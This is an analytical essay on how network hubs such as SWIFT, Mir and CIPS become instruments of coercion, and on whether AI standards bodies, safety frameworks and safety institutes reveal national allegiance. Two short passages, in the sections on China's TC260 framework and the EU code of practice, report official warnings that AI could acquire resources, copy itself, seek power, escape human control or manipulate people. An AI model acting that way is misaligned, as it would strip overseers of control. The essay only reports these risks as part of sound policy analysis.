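European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the bank that later became Citibank. About 500 firms used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, mostly because each new bank wanted to reach the banks already on it.

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that this kind of growth gives some states a way to coerce others. As newcomers keep joining the best-connected organisations, a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Both require domestic laws and agencies that let the government give the hub orders.

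The United States has used SWIFT both to gather financial information and to cut off Iranian banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly subpoenaed SWIFT's records, which was easier because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In early 2012, a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving Iranian banks. That March, the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. It reconnected many of them after the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2018, the United States left the deal and threatened sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected key Iranian banks again, even though the EU objected and SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium.

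The events of 2018 fit the theory less well than those of 2012. Farrell and Newman expected Washington to have trouble using SWIFT if Europe was united in opposing it, but a threat from Washington was enough to make SWIFT comply. American power over SWIFT probably came more from its member banks' need for dollars than from jurisdiction over the network.

It's also hard to say how much damage the disconnection did, because nobody can separate its effect from that of other sanctions. In 2012 the EU banned imports of Iranian oil as well, and the United States began to penalise foreign banks for dealing with Iran's central bank. The disconnection clearly hurt, since Iran's negotiators made a return to SWIFT one of their main demands.

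The most serious objection to the theory comes from earlier work by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who pioneered the study of interdependence. They expected global networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided as others filled the gaps. If they are right, each use of a hub as a weapon gives its targets a reason to build another, which makes the first less effective as a weapon. Farrell and Newman reply that a rival hub needs many users to move at the same time, which rarely happens. Russia and China have since provided a fairly good test of these claims.

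### Russia's substitute for SWIFT

In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. It later added others, including Sberbank, Russia's largest. Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia without SWIFT* (2025) gives estimates from Ukraine's foreign intelligence service that Russian traffic on SWIFT fell by more than half in 2022, to 70 million messages, and then to 18 million in 2024. Even at that level, Russia was far from completely isolated. Ukraine has an obvious interest in showing that sanctions work, and part of the fall came from domestic payments that moved to Russian systems.

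Russia's central bank had been preparing since 2014, when it created the System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS). Like SWIFT, SPFS only carries messages, so it is useful only to banks that already hold accounts with one another, as the Bank of Russia explains on its website. Joining SPFS doesn't give a Russian bank access to dollars.

SPFS grew quickly in 2022 but has since stalled. It had 584 participants at the end of 2024, 579 a year later and 573 in mid-2026, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). The number of messages fell by 11% in 2025, which the central bank attributes to several large banks temporarily using another of its systems. At the end of 2024, SPFS had 177 foreign members from 24 countries, according to Interfax's *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025).

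Russia's central bank stopped publishing its list of SPFS participants in April 2022, which let foreign banks join without public disclosure. The United States and the EU then made it riskier to be found out. In June 2024 the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using SPFS. That November the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, warned that it would regard joining as a "red flag" and might sanction any foreign bank that belonged (OFAC's *Sanctions Risk for Foreign Financial Institutions that Join Russian Financial Messaging System* (2024)). If a foreign bank joins now and its membership becomes known, Washington can infer a good deal about the bank's priorities.

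### How Mir cards became a liability

Bank cards are the clearest case of a technical convenience turning into a sign of allegiance. In 2014 Russia's central bank set up a company, NSPK, to process card payments, and NSPK then launched a card called Mir. In March 2022 Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations. Their existing Russian cards still worked at home, because NSPK had processed domestic payments since 2015, but no longer worked abroad (Interfax, 2022).

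Some Russian banks turned to China's UnionPay, which shops in many countries accept. In April 2022, OFAC (2022) urged American card companies to be careful with foreign card schemes that carried sanctioned banks' cards, and suggested asking those schemes to block such cards in the United States. A commentary on the guidance, *OFAC FAQ 1030*, took UnionPay to be the target. According to Russian press reports that month, UnionPay refused to work with Russia's sanctioned banks. China's government was on good terms with Russia, but UnionPay had a lot of foreign business to lose.

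The other option was Mir, which five Turkish banks, three of them state-owned, accepted by August 2022. Turkey belongs to NATO but had not joined the Western sanctions, and more than five million Russians visited the country that year. Banks in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and other parts of Central Asia also accepted Mir. A payment terminal can handle both Mir and Visa, so a bank could have commercial reasons to accept Mir regardless of its view of the war.

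On 15 September 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned NSPK's chief executive. It also warned that foreign banks signing "new or expanded agreements" with NSPK risked helping Russia evade sanctions (The Business Standard, *Russia vows to continue Mir bankcard expansion after new US sanctions*). The law firm Willkie noted that Treasury did not sanction NSPK itself. The warning also did not cover agreements already in force. Interfax (2022) reported the next day that Russia's central bank had responded that foreign partners make their own decisions about Mir.

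Two private Turkish banks, İşbank and DenizBank, suspended Mir on 19 September, and the three state banks followed within about two weeks of the warning. Kazakhstan's Halyk Bank and Uzbekistan's UzCard network also stopped accepting the cards that month. The banks dropped Mir because they feared losing their correspondent banks in New York. Quality and demand can't explain the decision, since the cards worked as well as before and the number of potential customers was rising. About 200,000 Russians entered Kazakhstan in the two weeks after Russia announced a military mobilisation on 21 September.

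After the warning, a bank that continued to accept Mir was taking a large risk for Russia's sake, so acceptance became a strong sign of allegiance. But an observer could learn very little from a bank dropping Mir, because the American penalty was so large that Russia's friends dropped it too. Kazakhstan, for example, has stayed in a Russian-led military alliance since Halyk Bank gave up the cards.

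The United States also allowed some innocent uses of Mir. In December 2022 OFAC wrote that it had no objection to Russian migrants in Kazakhstan using Mir for living expenses, though it would keep watching for evasion, according to Arbitration.ru's *Kazakh banks are permitted to conduct payment operations through Russia's "MIR" system* (2022). An exception like this lets a bank serve customers without appearing to take a side. But in February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned NSPK itself, and that spring most Armenian banks and Kyrgyzstan's card processor also dropped Mir. Inside Russia, Mir has done very well, with 493.9 million cards in circulation in April 2026, according to BTW Media.

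### China's CIPS

Before 2015, a foreign bank paying in yuan usually sent its instructions over SWIFT, and China's domestic systems settled the payment (Yicai Global, 2025). China then opened the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which settles such payments directly and can also carry the instructions. Direct participants hold accounts in CIPS, and indirect participants use it through a direct participant.

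CIPS opened with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants. By the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, and about 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions used it, according to People's Daily Online's *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (2026). The 192 countries and regions include some that CIPS reaches only through other banks. At the end of 2025, its participants came from 124 countries and regions, by China Daily's count.

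FXC Intelligence (2026) reports that average daily volume on CIPS reached a record 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) in March 2026 and was 674 billion yuan ($99 billion) in May. It links the March surge to the war with Iran and higher demand for yuan in the oil trade. But CIPS still relies on SWIFT to send messages for a large share of its transactions, and the yuan accounts for less than 3% of payments on SWIFT, compared with 51% for the dollar.

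CIPS membership is a poor guide to allegiance. The 19 founding direct participants included the Chinese subsidiaries of Citibank, HSBC and Deutsche Bank. In June 2025 six more foreign banks signed up, including banks from Thailand, an American treaty ally, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both close security partners of the United States (Shanghai government's *China launches RMB-denominated letter of credit service* (2025)). A bank can belong to both CIPS and SWIFT, and one whose customers trade with China has a good commercial reason to do so. An American bank could hardly stay in CIPS if Washington treated membership in it the way it treats membership in SPFS.

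Keohane and Nye's objection therefore looks about half right. More than a decade after SWIFT first cut off Iran, no other messaging network is close to replacing SWIFT, which supports Farrell and Newman. But a country under sanctions only needs a way to get paid by its main customers. Iran has used yuan payment channels to settle most of its oil sales to China, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says* describes. A chokepoint can therefore become less effective against the country under sanctions even while most of the world still depends on it.

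### mBridge and the meaning of leaving

The mBridge project is meant to avoid the use of correspondent banks. Participating central banks issue digital versions of their currencies on a shared ledger, and commercial banks use them to pay each other directly. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, developed mBridge with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined as an observer in 2023 and took part in trials from 2024. According to Al-Eqtisadiah's *المركزي السعودي* (2026), more than 25 central banks and international organisations were observers, including the European Central Bank. Interest in mBridge in those years therefore didn't mark an institution as China's partner.

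The BIS left mBridge in October 2024, about a week after Russia had promoted a new payment system at a summit of the BRICS countries. Agustín Carstens, the head of the BIS, said that the project was mature enough for its partners to run, and that the BIS was not leaving because of failure or politics. That may be true, but the timing made people doubt it. The departure didn't change the technology, but it left mBridge without its neutral sponsor, and the press now routinely calls the project China-led. Chinese use also dominates it. A Chinese central bank official said that mBridge had settled $69 billion in 18 months, about 95% of it in digital yuan. That total is less than CIPS handled on an average day in May.

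In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Saudi Arabia had also left mBridge. *China suffers another setback in effort to de-dollarize global finance* (Ma, 2026) presented the exit as a defeat for Beijing. But the Saudi central bank had left in May 2025, at the end of a planned trial, and hardly anyone noticed for 16 months. One person familiar with the matter denied that the exit implied American pressure, and another said that the Saudis were still engaging discreetly (Ya Libnan's *Saudi Arabia quits China-led mBridge digital currency project, FT reports* (2026)). A Chinese commentary, 观察者网's *沙特完成测试中国主导的多边支付系统，未继续参与* (2026), argues that neither joining mBridge nor leaving it meant a change of sides, because Saudi Arabia has pegged its currency to the dollar since 1986 and also has a currency swap agreement with China. 观察者网 has its own reasons to play down a Chinese setback, but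 the peg and the swap are good evidence for this view.

### The message format they share

ISO 20022 is an international standard for financial messages. It gives each piece of information, such as the payer's name or the purpose of a payment, a defined place that software can read. CIPS has used it since opening in 2015. SWIFT began moving cross-border payments to it in 2023 and ended the main transition period in November 2025. The American settlement systems Fedwire and CHIPS have also switched, and SPFS carries ISO 20022 messages alongside SWIFT's own formats. SWIFT maintains the official catalogue of ISO 20022 messages, which its rivals also use.

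The message formats don't match exactly, because each network has its own rules about which optional details to include, and CIPS messages can carry text in Chinese. A bank may therefore have to adapt a message before passing it from one network to the other, but it doesn't have to translate between unrelated formats.

As with 5G, the divided networks share a technical standard, and hardly anyone treats using it as a political act. The shared format also makes it easier to divide the networks further, because a bank whose software already produces ISO 20022 messages for SWIFT needs less work to connect to CIPS. The format has helped China build an alternative to SWIFT, and it hasn't stopped anyone from shutting a bank out.

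### Why an AI safety test has no hub

The comparison with AI fails because a published safety test has no central hub. SWIFT can cut a bank off from thousands of others, but any laboratory with the necessary skill, computing power and access to a model can run a published test, whether or not the government that wrote it approves. Farrell and Newman exempt markets with many suppliers and no need for network infrastructure from their theory, and published tests are closer to those markets than to SWIFT.

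A government that wants to turn an AI standard into a loyalty test would therefore need a penalty from outside the standard. This can work, as Mir shows. The United States didn't control Mir, so it used access to dollars as leverage. In AI, advanced chips or the threat in the draft American letter on Pax Silica could serve the same purpose. But a penalty for using a foreign safety test would be much harder to enforce, because a government can run the test in secret, while anyone can see which cards a shop accepts.

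Shared records of AI failures would be more like SWIFT. If many countries sent their incident reports to one database, the government with legal power over its host could read about other countries' weaknesses or shut a rival out. Countries would have good reason to care where the database was hosted, even if they all agreed on the reporting form.

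## AI standards in ISO, the ITU and the European bodies

Countries can compete over who writes a safety test, although nobody can stop a laboratory from running it once it is published. Most formal international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a committee that ISO and IEC run through JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. JTC 1 set up SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok and appointed an American chair, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. American relations with both China and Russia have become much worse since then, but delegations from all three countries still attended JTC 1's meeting in São Paulo in May 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

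### How SC 42 makes a standard

Each participating member has one vote, so Ireland's vote counts as much as China's. A new project usually starts with a proposal from a national body. The proposal passes if two-thirds of the members that vote support it and at least five members promise to supply experts. A working group then writes the text. National bodies nominate its experts, but the experts speak for themselves and not for their governments.

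The group sends its draft to the national bodies for comments and revises it until no member maintains a serious objection. National bodies then vote on a nearly finished text, under the same two thresholds that WAPI failed to meet in 2006. If the text needs technical changes after that, they vote again before ISO publishes it.

ISO allows 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study based on 50 interviews with standards experts. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, came out on 18 December 2023, nearly four months after the due date given in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023).

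SC 42 is a poor place for a government to show its allegiance, because outsiders can't see much of the committee's work and unanimity is the default. ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login, and Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records 34 resolutions from one week near Versailles, which delegates passed unanimously unless the text notes otherwise.

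### Who takes part and who leads

An archived ISO page shows that in December 2020 SC 42 had 31 participating members, 16 observing members and six published standards. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, 26 observing members, 40 published standards and 61 active projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). More than 800 experts were involved, and about a third of the member countries were developing countries.

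Americans hold the most senior posts. Wael William Diab, the original chair, will serve until the end of 2027, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat. ANSI also nominated Laura Lindsay, who will chair JTC 1 from 2027 to 2029, according to ISO (2026).

The business plan of the main international committee on AI names 15 convenors, who lead its working groups and joint working groups. Thirteen come from the United States, Japan, Australia and western Europe, one from South Africa, and one from China, who leads the group on computational methods. Convenors are supposed to be neutral, so their nationalities don't measure influence over the text of standards, but they don't fit the idea that China has captured the committee.

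National labels can also hide company influence. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described large technology companies placing experts in several national committees at once, which lets one company influence several votes. For example, Ireland's standards body supplied the convenor of the group on foundational standards, whom Faveri and colleagues thanked in November 2025 as a standards officer at Microsoft. Companies are allowed to do this, and many countries depend on company experts because nobody else will pay for the work.

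Poorer countries have votes but often can't make much use of them. One interviewee thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, and delegations from the Global South often abstained because they had participated less in the discussions. An abstention in SC 42 is therefore more likely to reflect a delegation's lack of staff than its government's wish to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing.

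### The management standard that rivals share

Several countries have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024)* (2024) is an identical adoption, and so are the versions in Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* and Singapore Standards eShop's *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024). China issued its version, *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), in November 2024. Its cover gives the number and title of the international standard, and it appears to be a direct translation.

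Russia also has a version of ISO/IEC 42001. Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71484.3-2024* (2024), a Russian standard on data quality, cites it as GOST R ISO/IEC 42001. Russian standards bodies normally use that form of number for texts identical to the international standard.

| Country | National version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | AS ISO/IEC 42001 | February 2024 |
| United States | INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001 | 2024 |
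| Singapore | SS ISO/IEC 42001 | 2024 |
| China | GB/T 45081 | 28 November 2024 |
| Russia | GOST R ISO/IEC 42001 | Cited in a standard numbered 2024 |
| Japan | JIS Q 42001 | 20 August 2025 |

The Japanese Standards Association published the last of these. Russia has borrowed other work from SC 42. Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71476-2024* (2024), which sets out Russian AI terminology, draws on the committee's standard for AI concepts and terms.

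Companies on both sides hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Roberts and Ziosi list the American developer Anthropic among the standard's early users. In July 2025 the technology company Yandex became the first Russian company to receive a certificate, after an audit by TÜV Austria, according to www1.ru's *Russian Artificial Intelligence Meets Global Safety and Ethics Standards* (2025). An auditor from an EU country was still checking a Russian company's AI management more than three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine.

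The United States, China and Russia all have national versions of ISO/IEC 42001, so adopting the standard doesn't mark allegiance. Refusing it might, if a country had no ordinary reason to refuse. Governments have few such reasons, since ISO (2023) sells the text to anyone for 225 Swiss francs and a government that adopts the standard can still add its own rules.

The choice of auditor could become more political than the choice of standard, as it did when American regulators stopped recognising some Chinese laboratories that test phones.

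### Comparing countries' capacity for standards

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compared how well 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it, and one of the project's three leaders works at Cambridge. The team searched public documents up to the end of August 2026 and answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S, the highest, to D on every indicator. They deliberately didn't combine the tiers into national scores or rankings.

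For the standards indicator, the team asked whether a country had published national AI standards, was a participating member of SC 42, ran a certification or testing scheme, had issued or revised standards since 2024, and had a public plan for more. A country needed all five for tier S, and the first two plus one other for tier A. About two-thirds of the countries reached S or A, which made standards one of the strongest areas in the assessment.

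The tiers mostly measure how far a country has joined the shared system. A country that adopts an ISO text unchanged counts as having a national standard, while one that writes excellent standards but stays out of SC 42 can't rise above tier B. The United States and China both meet the first two conditions. The results also depend on what governments publish, because the team recorded "no" whenever it found no evidence.

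Fewer than 30% of the countries reached tier S or A on a different indicator, which covers mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. To reach tier A, a country needs cross-border investigations and rulings on foreign AI providers, and membership of a mutual recognition arrangement only makes a difference at tier S. The low share therefore doesn't show that countries share standards but distrust one another's certificates.

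### Facial recognition at the ITU

Governments have a more direct role in the ITU. Companies can join and submit drafts, but only member states vote. When a proposed standard has implications for policy or regulation, the ITU first consults all its member governments. At least 70% of those that reply must agree to let a study group decide on the standard, which then passes only if no government at the meeting objects. Most technical standards go through a faster procedure in which a single government can't block approval.

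In December 2019 the Financial Times reported on leaked drafts from this process. ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The uses in one draft included police monitoring of public places and checks on employee attendance. Critics thought such drafts went beyond engineering into policy. Mehwish Ansari of the free-speech group Article 19 pointed out that ITU standards meetings had virtually no experts on human rights or data protection.

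The report caused alarm mainly because governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often turn ITU standards into national policy, partly because they lack the staff to write their own. Many of them were also buying Chinese cameras. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries, 36 of which had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects.

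The index counts equipment purchases, though, not adoptions of ITU standards. American companies supplied 32 countries in the index. A city that bought Huawei cameras may have wanted a low price or a Chinese loan, and it could have bought them whether or not the ITU had approved a standard. There is good evidence that Chinese surveillance technology is widely used, but only weak evidence that ITU standards are the cause.

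The fate of the individual drafts is much harder to trace. The ITU had published standards on intelligent video surveillance, and on cloud storage for it, before 2019, so the companies were extending existing work. Approval alone would not have bound any government.

The ITU also hasn't become the main place for writing AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi say its work has concentrated on using AI in telecoms networks. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups its AI work into three areas: standards and policy, solutions and knowledge, and skills and capacity.

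The ITU's 2022 election for secretary-general may not be a better test of allegiance than its standards, because the ballot was secret and a government could vote for either candidate without its allies finding out. Member states chose the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin over the Russian Rashid Ismailov by 139 votes to 25 that September, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### China's own safety framework

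China also develops AI standards at home through TC260, its national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 wrote the content-security tests for Chinese chatbots. It published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later.

TC260 used the framework to classify risks and match them with technical and organisational countermeasures. It isn't strictly a technical standard, because a tester couldn't pass or fail a model against it. The first version separates risks inherent in AI, such as flaws in models and data, from risks that arise in its use.

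That first version listed loss of control among the ethical risks of AI. It warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control part of one of the framework's guiding principles and gave more attention to AI systems spreading knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It includes a scheme for grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and it recommends that humans keep control of critical decisions.

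These are mostly the same dangers that worry Western researchers, so a foreign government could find the framework useful whatever it thought of Beijing. TC260 published it in English as well as Chinese, presumably with foreign readers in mind.

Technical contacts between China and Europe have also continued. A World Internet Conference report on AI standards (Hu, Yang et al., 2025) had contributors from Huawei and Lenovo, as well as from the British Standards Institution and an EU project that places a standards expert in China.

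### Washington's response

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House criticized AI proposals from international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD and the ITU. It objected to regulation it considered burdensome and to Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

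The White House also wanted to export a complete package of American hardware, models, software, applications and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It thus openly linked the use of American standards to membership of a bloc. But the plan didn't specify which standards it meant, and if a country took the package for its chips, its acceptance of the standards would be very weak evidence of allegiance.

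American agencies have since worked largely through the existing bodies. In February 2026 CAISI, the US government centre that tests advanced AI, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One aim of the initiative is American leadership in international standards bodies. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also runs a "zero drafts" project, which predates the Action Plan. The agency collects comments on a preliminary text and then offers it to a standards body. This can save months of drafting and gives American officials a chance to frame the subject first.

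The United States also took part when ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) met in Chengdu, China, in November 2025. This resembles the American approach to 5G standards. Withdrawing from SC 42 would be a much clearer sign of a split, but the United States would lose the chair, the secretariat and a good deal of influence over the texts.

### Europe and the price of market access

In Europe, AI standards get their legal effect from the AI Act. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A system that meets a standard is presumed to comply with the Act only after the European Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

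An American or Chinese company that follows a JTC 21 standard most likely wants European customers, so its compliance isn't a sign of loyalty to the EU. Roberts and Ziosi think it is still unclear whether companies will also use the European standards in other countries. If they do, it will most likely be because following one procedure is cheaper than following two.

European officials care about who writes the standards. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinational companies had too many votes in ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, where companies are direct members. It later asked CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies vote, to write the standards for the AI Act. Foreign companies can still take part in JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee on AI, through their European offices, as Microsoft and Huawei have done.

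Some of SC 42's international standards will become European ones, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* is a draft European version of the management standard. But EU researchers found that others didn't cover what the AI Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about how an organisation manages AI to meet its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate draft on quality management, prEN 18286, which went out for public comment in October 2025. The EU had a good legal reason to depart from a text that both its allies and its rivals had adopted.

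The European standards are late. The Commission wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some drafts skip the last formal vote, aiming to have the standards ready in the final quarter of 2026. The EU then postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. At the end of 2026, companies therefore don't yet need a JTC 21 standard to sell a high-risk system in Europe, and those that follow the drafts are preparing for the later deadlines.

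### Who signed the European code

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. No European standard for these models existed, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance in some other way.

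The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Mistral from France. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers was on the list.

American companies split over whether to sign the code, although they had the same government and wanted the same market. This suggests that signing was not a sign of loyalty to Europe or defiance of Washington. The companies differed mainly in how they judged the legal risk and the cost of complying. The absence of Chinese signatures is slightly stronger evidence of allegiance, but a Chinese company with few European customers had little to gain from signing the code and could comply without it.

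The safety chapter covers some of the same risks as TC260's framework. Signatories with the most capable models must assess whether those models could escape human control, manipulate people harmfully, or help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Europe and China have both put loss of control into official documents without waiting for ISO.

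### Are the formal bodies too slow?

Roberts and Ziosi argue that ISO, IEC and the ITU shouldn't standardise the frontier of AI. In their view, these bodies are good at "trailing-edge" problems, where experts already know what works and a standard can describe good management or procedure. They want quicker organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and industry groups like MLCommons, which develops tests for AI systems, to write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, such as how to test a new kind of model. The formal bodies could then refer to those specifications in their own standards.

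The timing supports the view that formal standards develop too slowly for AI. A 36-month project that started when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have finished in March 2026, after several generations of newer models. The European standards for high-risk AI and the code of practice make a useful comparison because the Commission wanted both. It requested the standards in May 2023, and they missed their April 2025 deadline. Drafting of the code began in September 2024, and the Commission published the finished text in July 2025, a little over nine months later. The code is less detailed than a technical standard, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in speed, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

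Roberts and Ziosi's study is a limited guide to safety tests because its case study, fairness in language models, is unusually hard to standardise. One interviewee mentioned an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination that would be illegal to apply in Britain. Countries have no comparable legal disagreement about whether a model has broken into a test computer. A standard for measuring hacking ability might therefore face fewer disputes over values, but it would still go out of date quickly, and governments would want to keep some details secret.

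SC 42 is trying to bring its standards closer to frontier AI. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a document on testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Delegates from more than 35 national bodies, including the American and Chinese ones, were due to discuss it in April 2026, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Seven months earlier, SC 42 had reserved the same number in its business plan for a different kind of testing, at least five years away.

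The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia gives the document's status as "AWI TS", which means an approved project for a technical specification, the format ISO uses when a subject isn't ready for a full standard. Even on the 18-month schedule, a project that began in April 2026 would not finish until October 2027. Singapore's own officials warned that standards had to keep up with the technology, according to *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026).

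For frontier models, most of the competition takes place outside the formal standards bodies, and several leading developers have largely stayed away from them. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI, for example, was mostly absent because AI companies don't need common standards to make their products work. The developers deal instead with industry groups and safety institutes, whose international network has begun to agree on testing methods.

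The formal bodies could still become important. Unlike a safety institute's test, an ISO standard has special status under the WTO agreement and is easier for governments to write into law. ISO also has a procedure for approving specifications written by outside organisations. A country whose institute produces the first widely used test would therefore have a good chance of seeing it become the international standard.

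Its rivals could vote at that point. A full international standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so if only SC 42's 49 participating members voted, 13 could block it. Such a vote would reveal far more about allegiance than anything SC 42 has done so far, especially if the countries that voted no had already been using the test at home.

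## The international network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first one in 2023. A year later, nine governments and the European Commission formed an international network of these institutes, without China. Membership therefore looks like a sign of allegiance, though a fairly weak one, because members get little that outsiders can't have. The institute that writes the first widely used test of frontier AI will probably have already tried its methods with foreign partners.

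### Who joined and who didn't

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their institutes were at very different stages. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief from a European think tank, put the British institute's funding at £100 million and the American one's at $10 million for 2024/25. Both countries had built new institutes, while the EU and Singapore gave the job to existing bodies.

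The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance on matters such as interpreting tests, and including countries at all levels of development. The European Commission wanted members to reach "complementary testing" eventually. That could have been a step towards mutual recognition, but the founders didn't promise to accept one another's results.

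The founding members were Kenya and all the Seoul signatories except Germany and Italy. The founders' statement contains no membership criteria. Germany and Italy may have been content for the Commission to represent them, although France joined separately.

The network's membership closely matches American security ties. Most members are treaty allies of the United States, Singapore is a close security partner, and Washington had named Kenya a major non-NATO ally in June 2024. But most had already agreed in Seoul to work together on AI safety, so the membership doesn't show how much the security ties mattered.

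Kenya is the most informative case, because it joined without having signed the Seoul statement. It gave a group of mostly rich countries an African member, and it could supply experts who speak Kiswahili. Its new status as an American ally may also have helped. But Kenya had built its main railway with Chinese loans, and joining the Network didn't require it to give up anything it got from China, so its membership is weak evidence of its loyalties.

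China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks agreed by 28 countries and the EU in Britain in November 2023. It also attended the Seoul summit. The Network's founders didn't mention China in their mission statement. China hadn't signed the Seoul statement, but neither had Kenya, a founding member. China also had no safety institute, but the Network accepted other "government mandated offices". A policy brief, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), identified two Chinese bodies that were similar to safety institutes in some ways, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

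The remaining explanations are political. According to the same brief, American suspicion would probably be the main barrier to setting standards with China, and China might be reluctant to join a group made up mostly of American partners. Both explanations are plausible, and China's absence alone doesn't show whether the founders excluded it or it preferred not to join.

In February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including the two above, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It does more to represent Chinese experts internationally than to test models. Since then, the lack of a counterpart has been a poor reason to exclude China, but in July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members as at its launch.

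India isn't a member either. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and announced its own safety institute in January 2025, to be built around universities and other existing institutions. The Network even planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. India may have stayed out because it has long avoided exclusive alignment, but the reason may be more mundane, such as how new its institute is. Its absence doesn't make it a partner of China.

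### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and met weekly to compare their work. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. That didn't matter much, because the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

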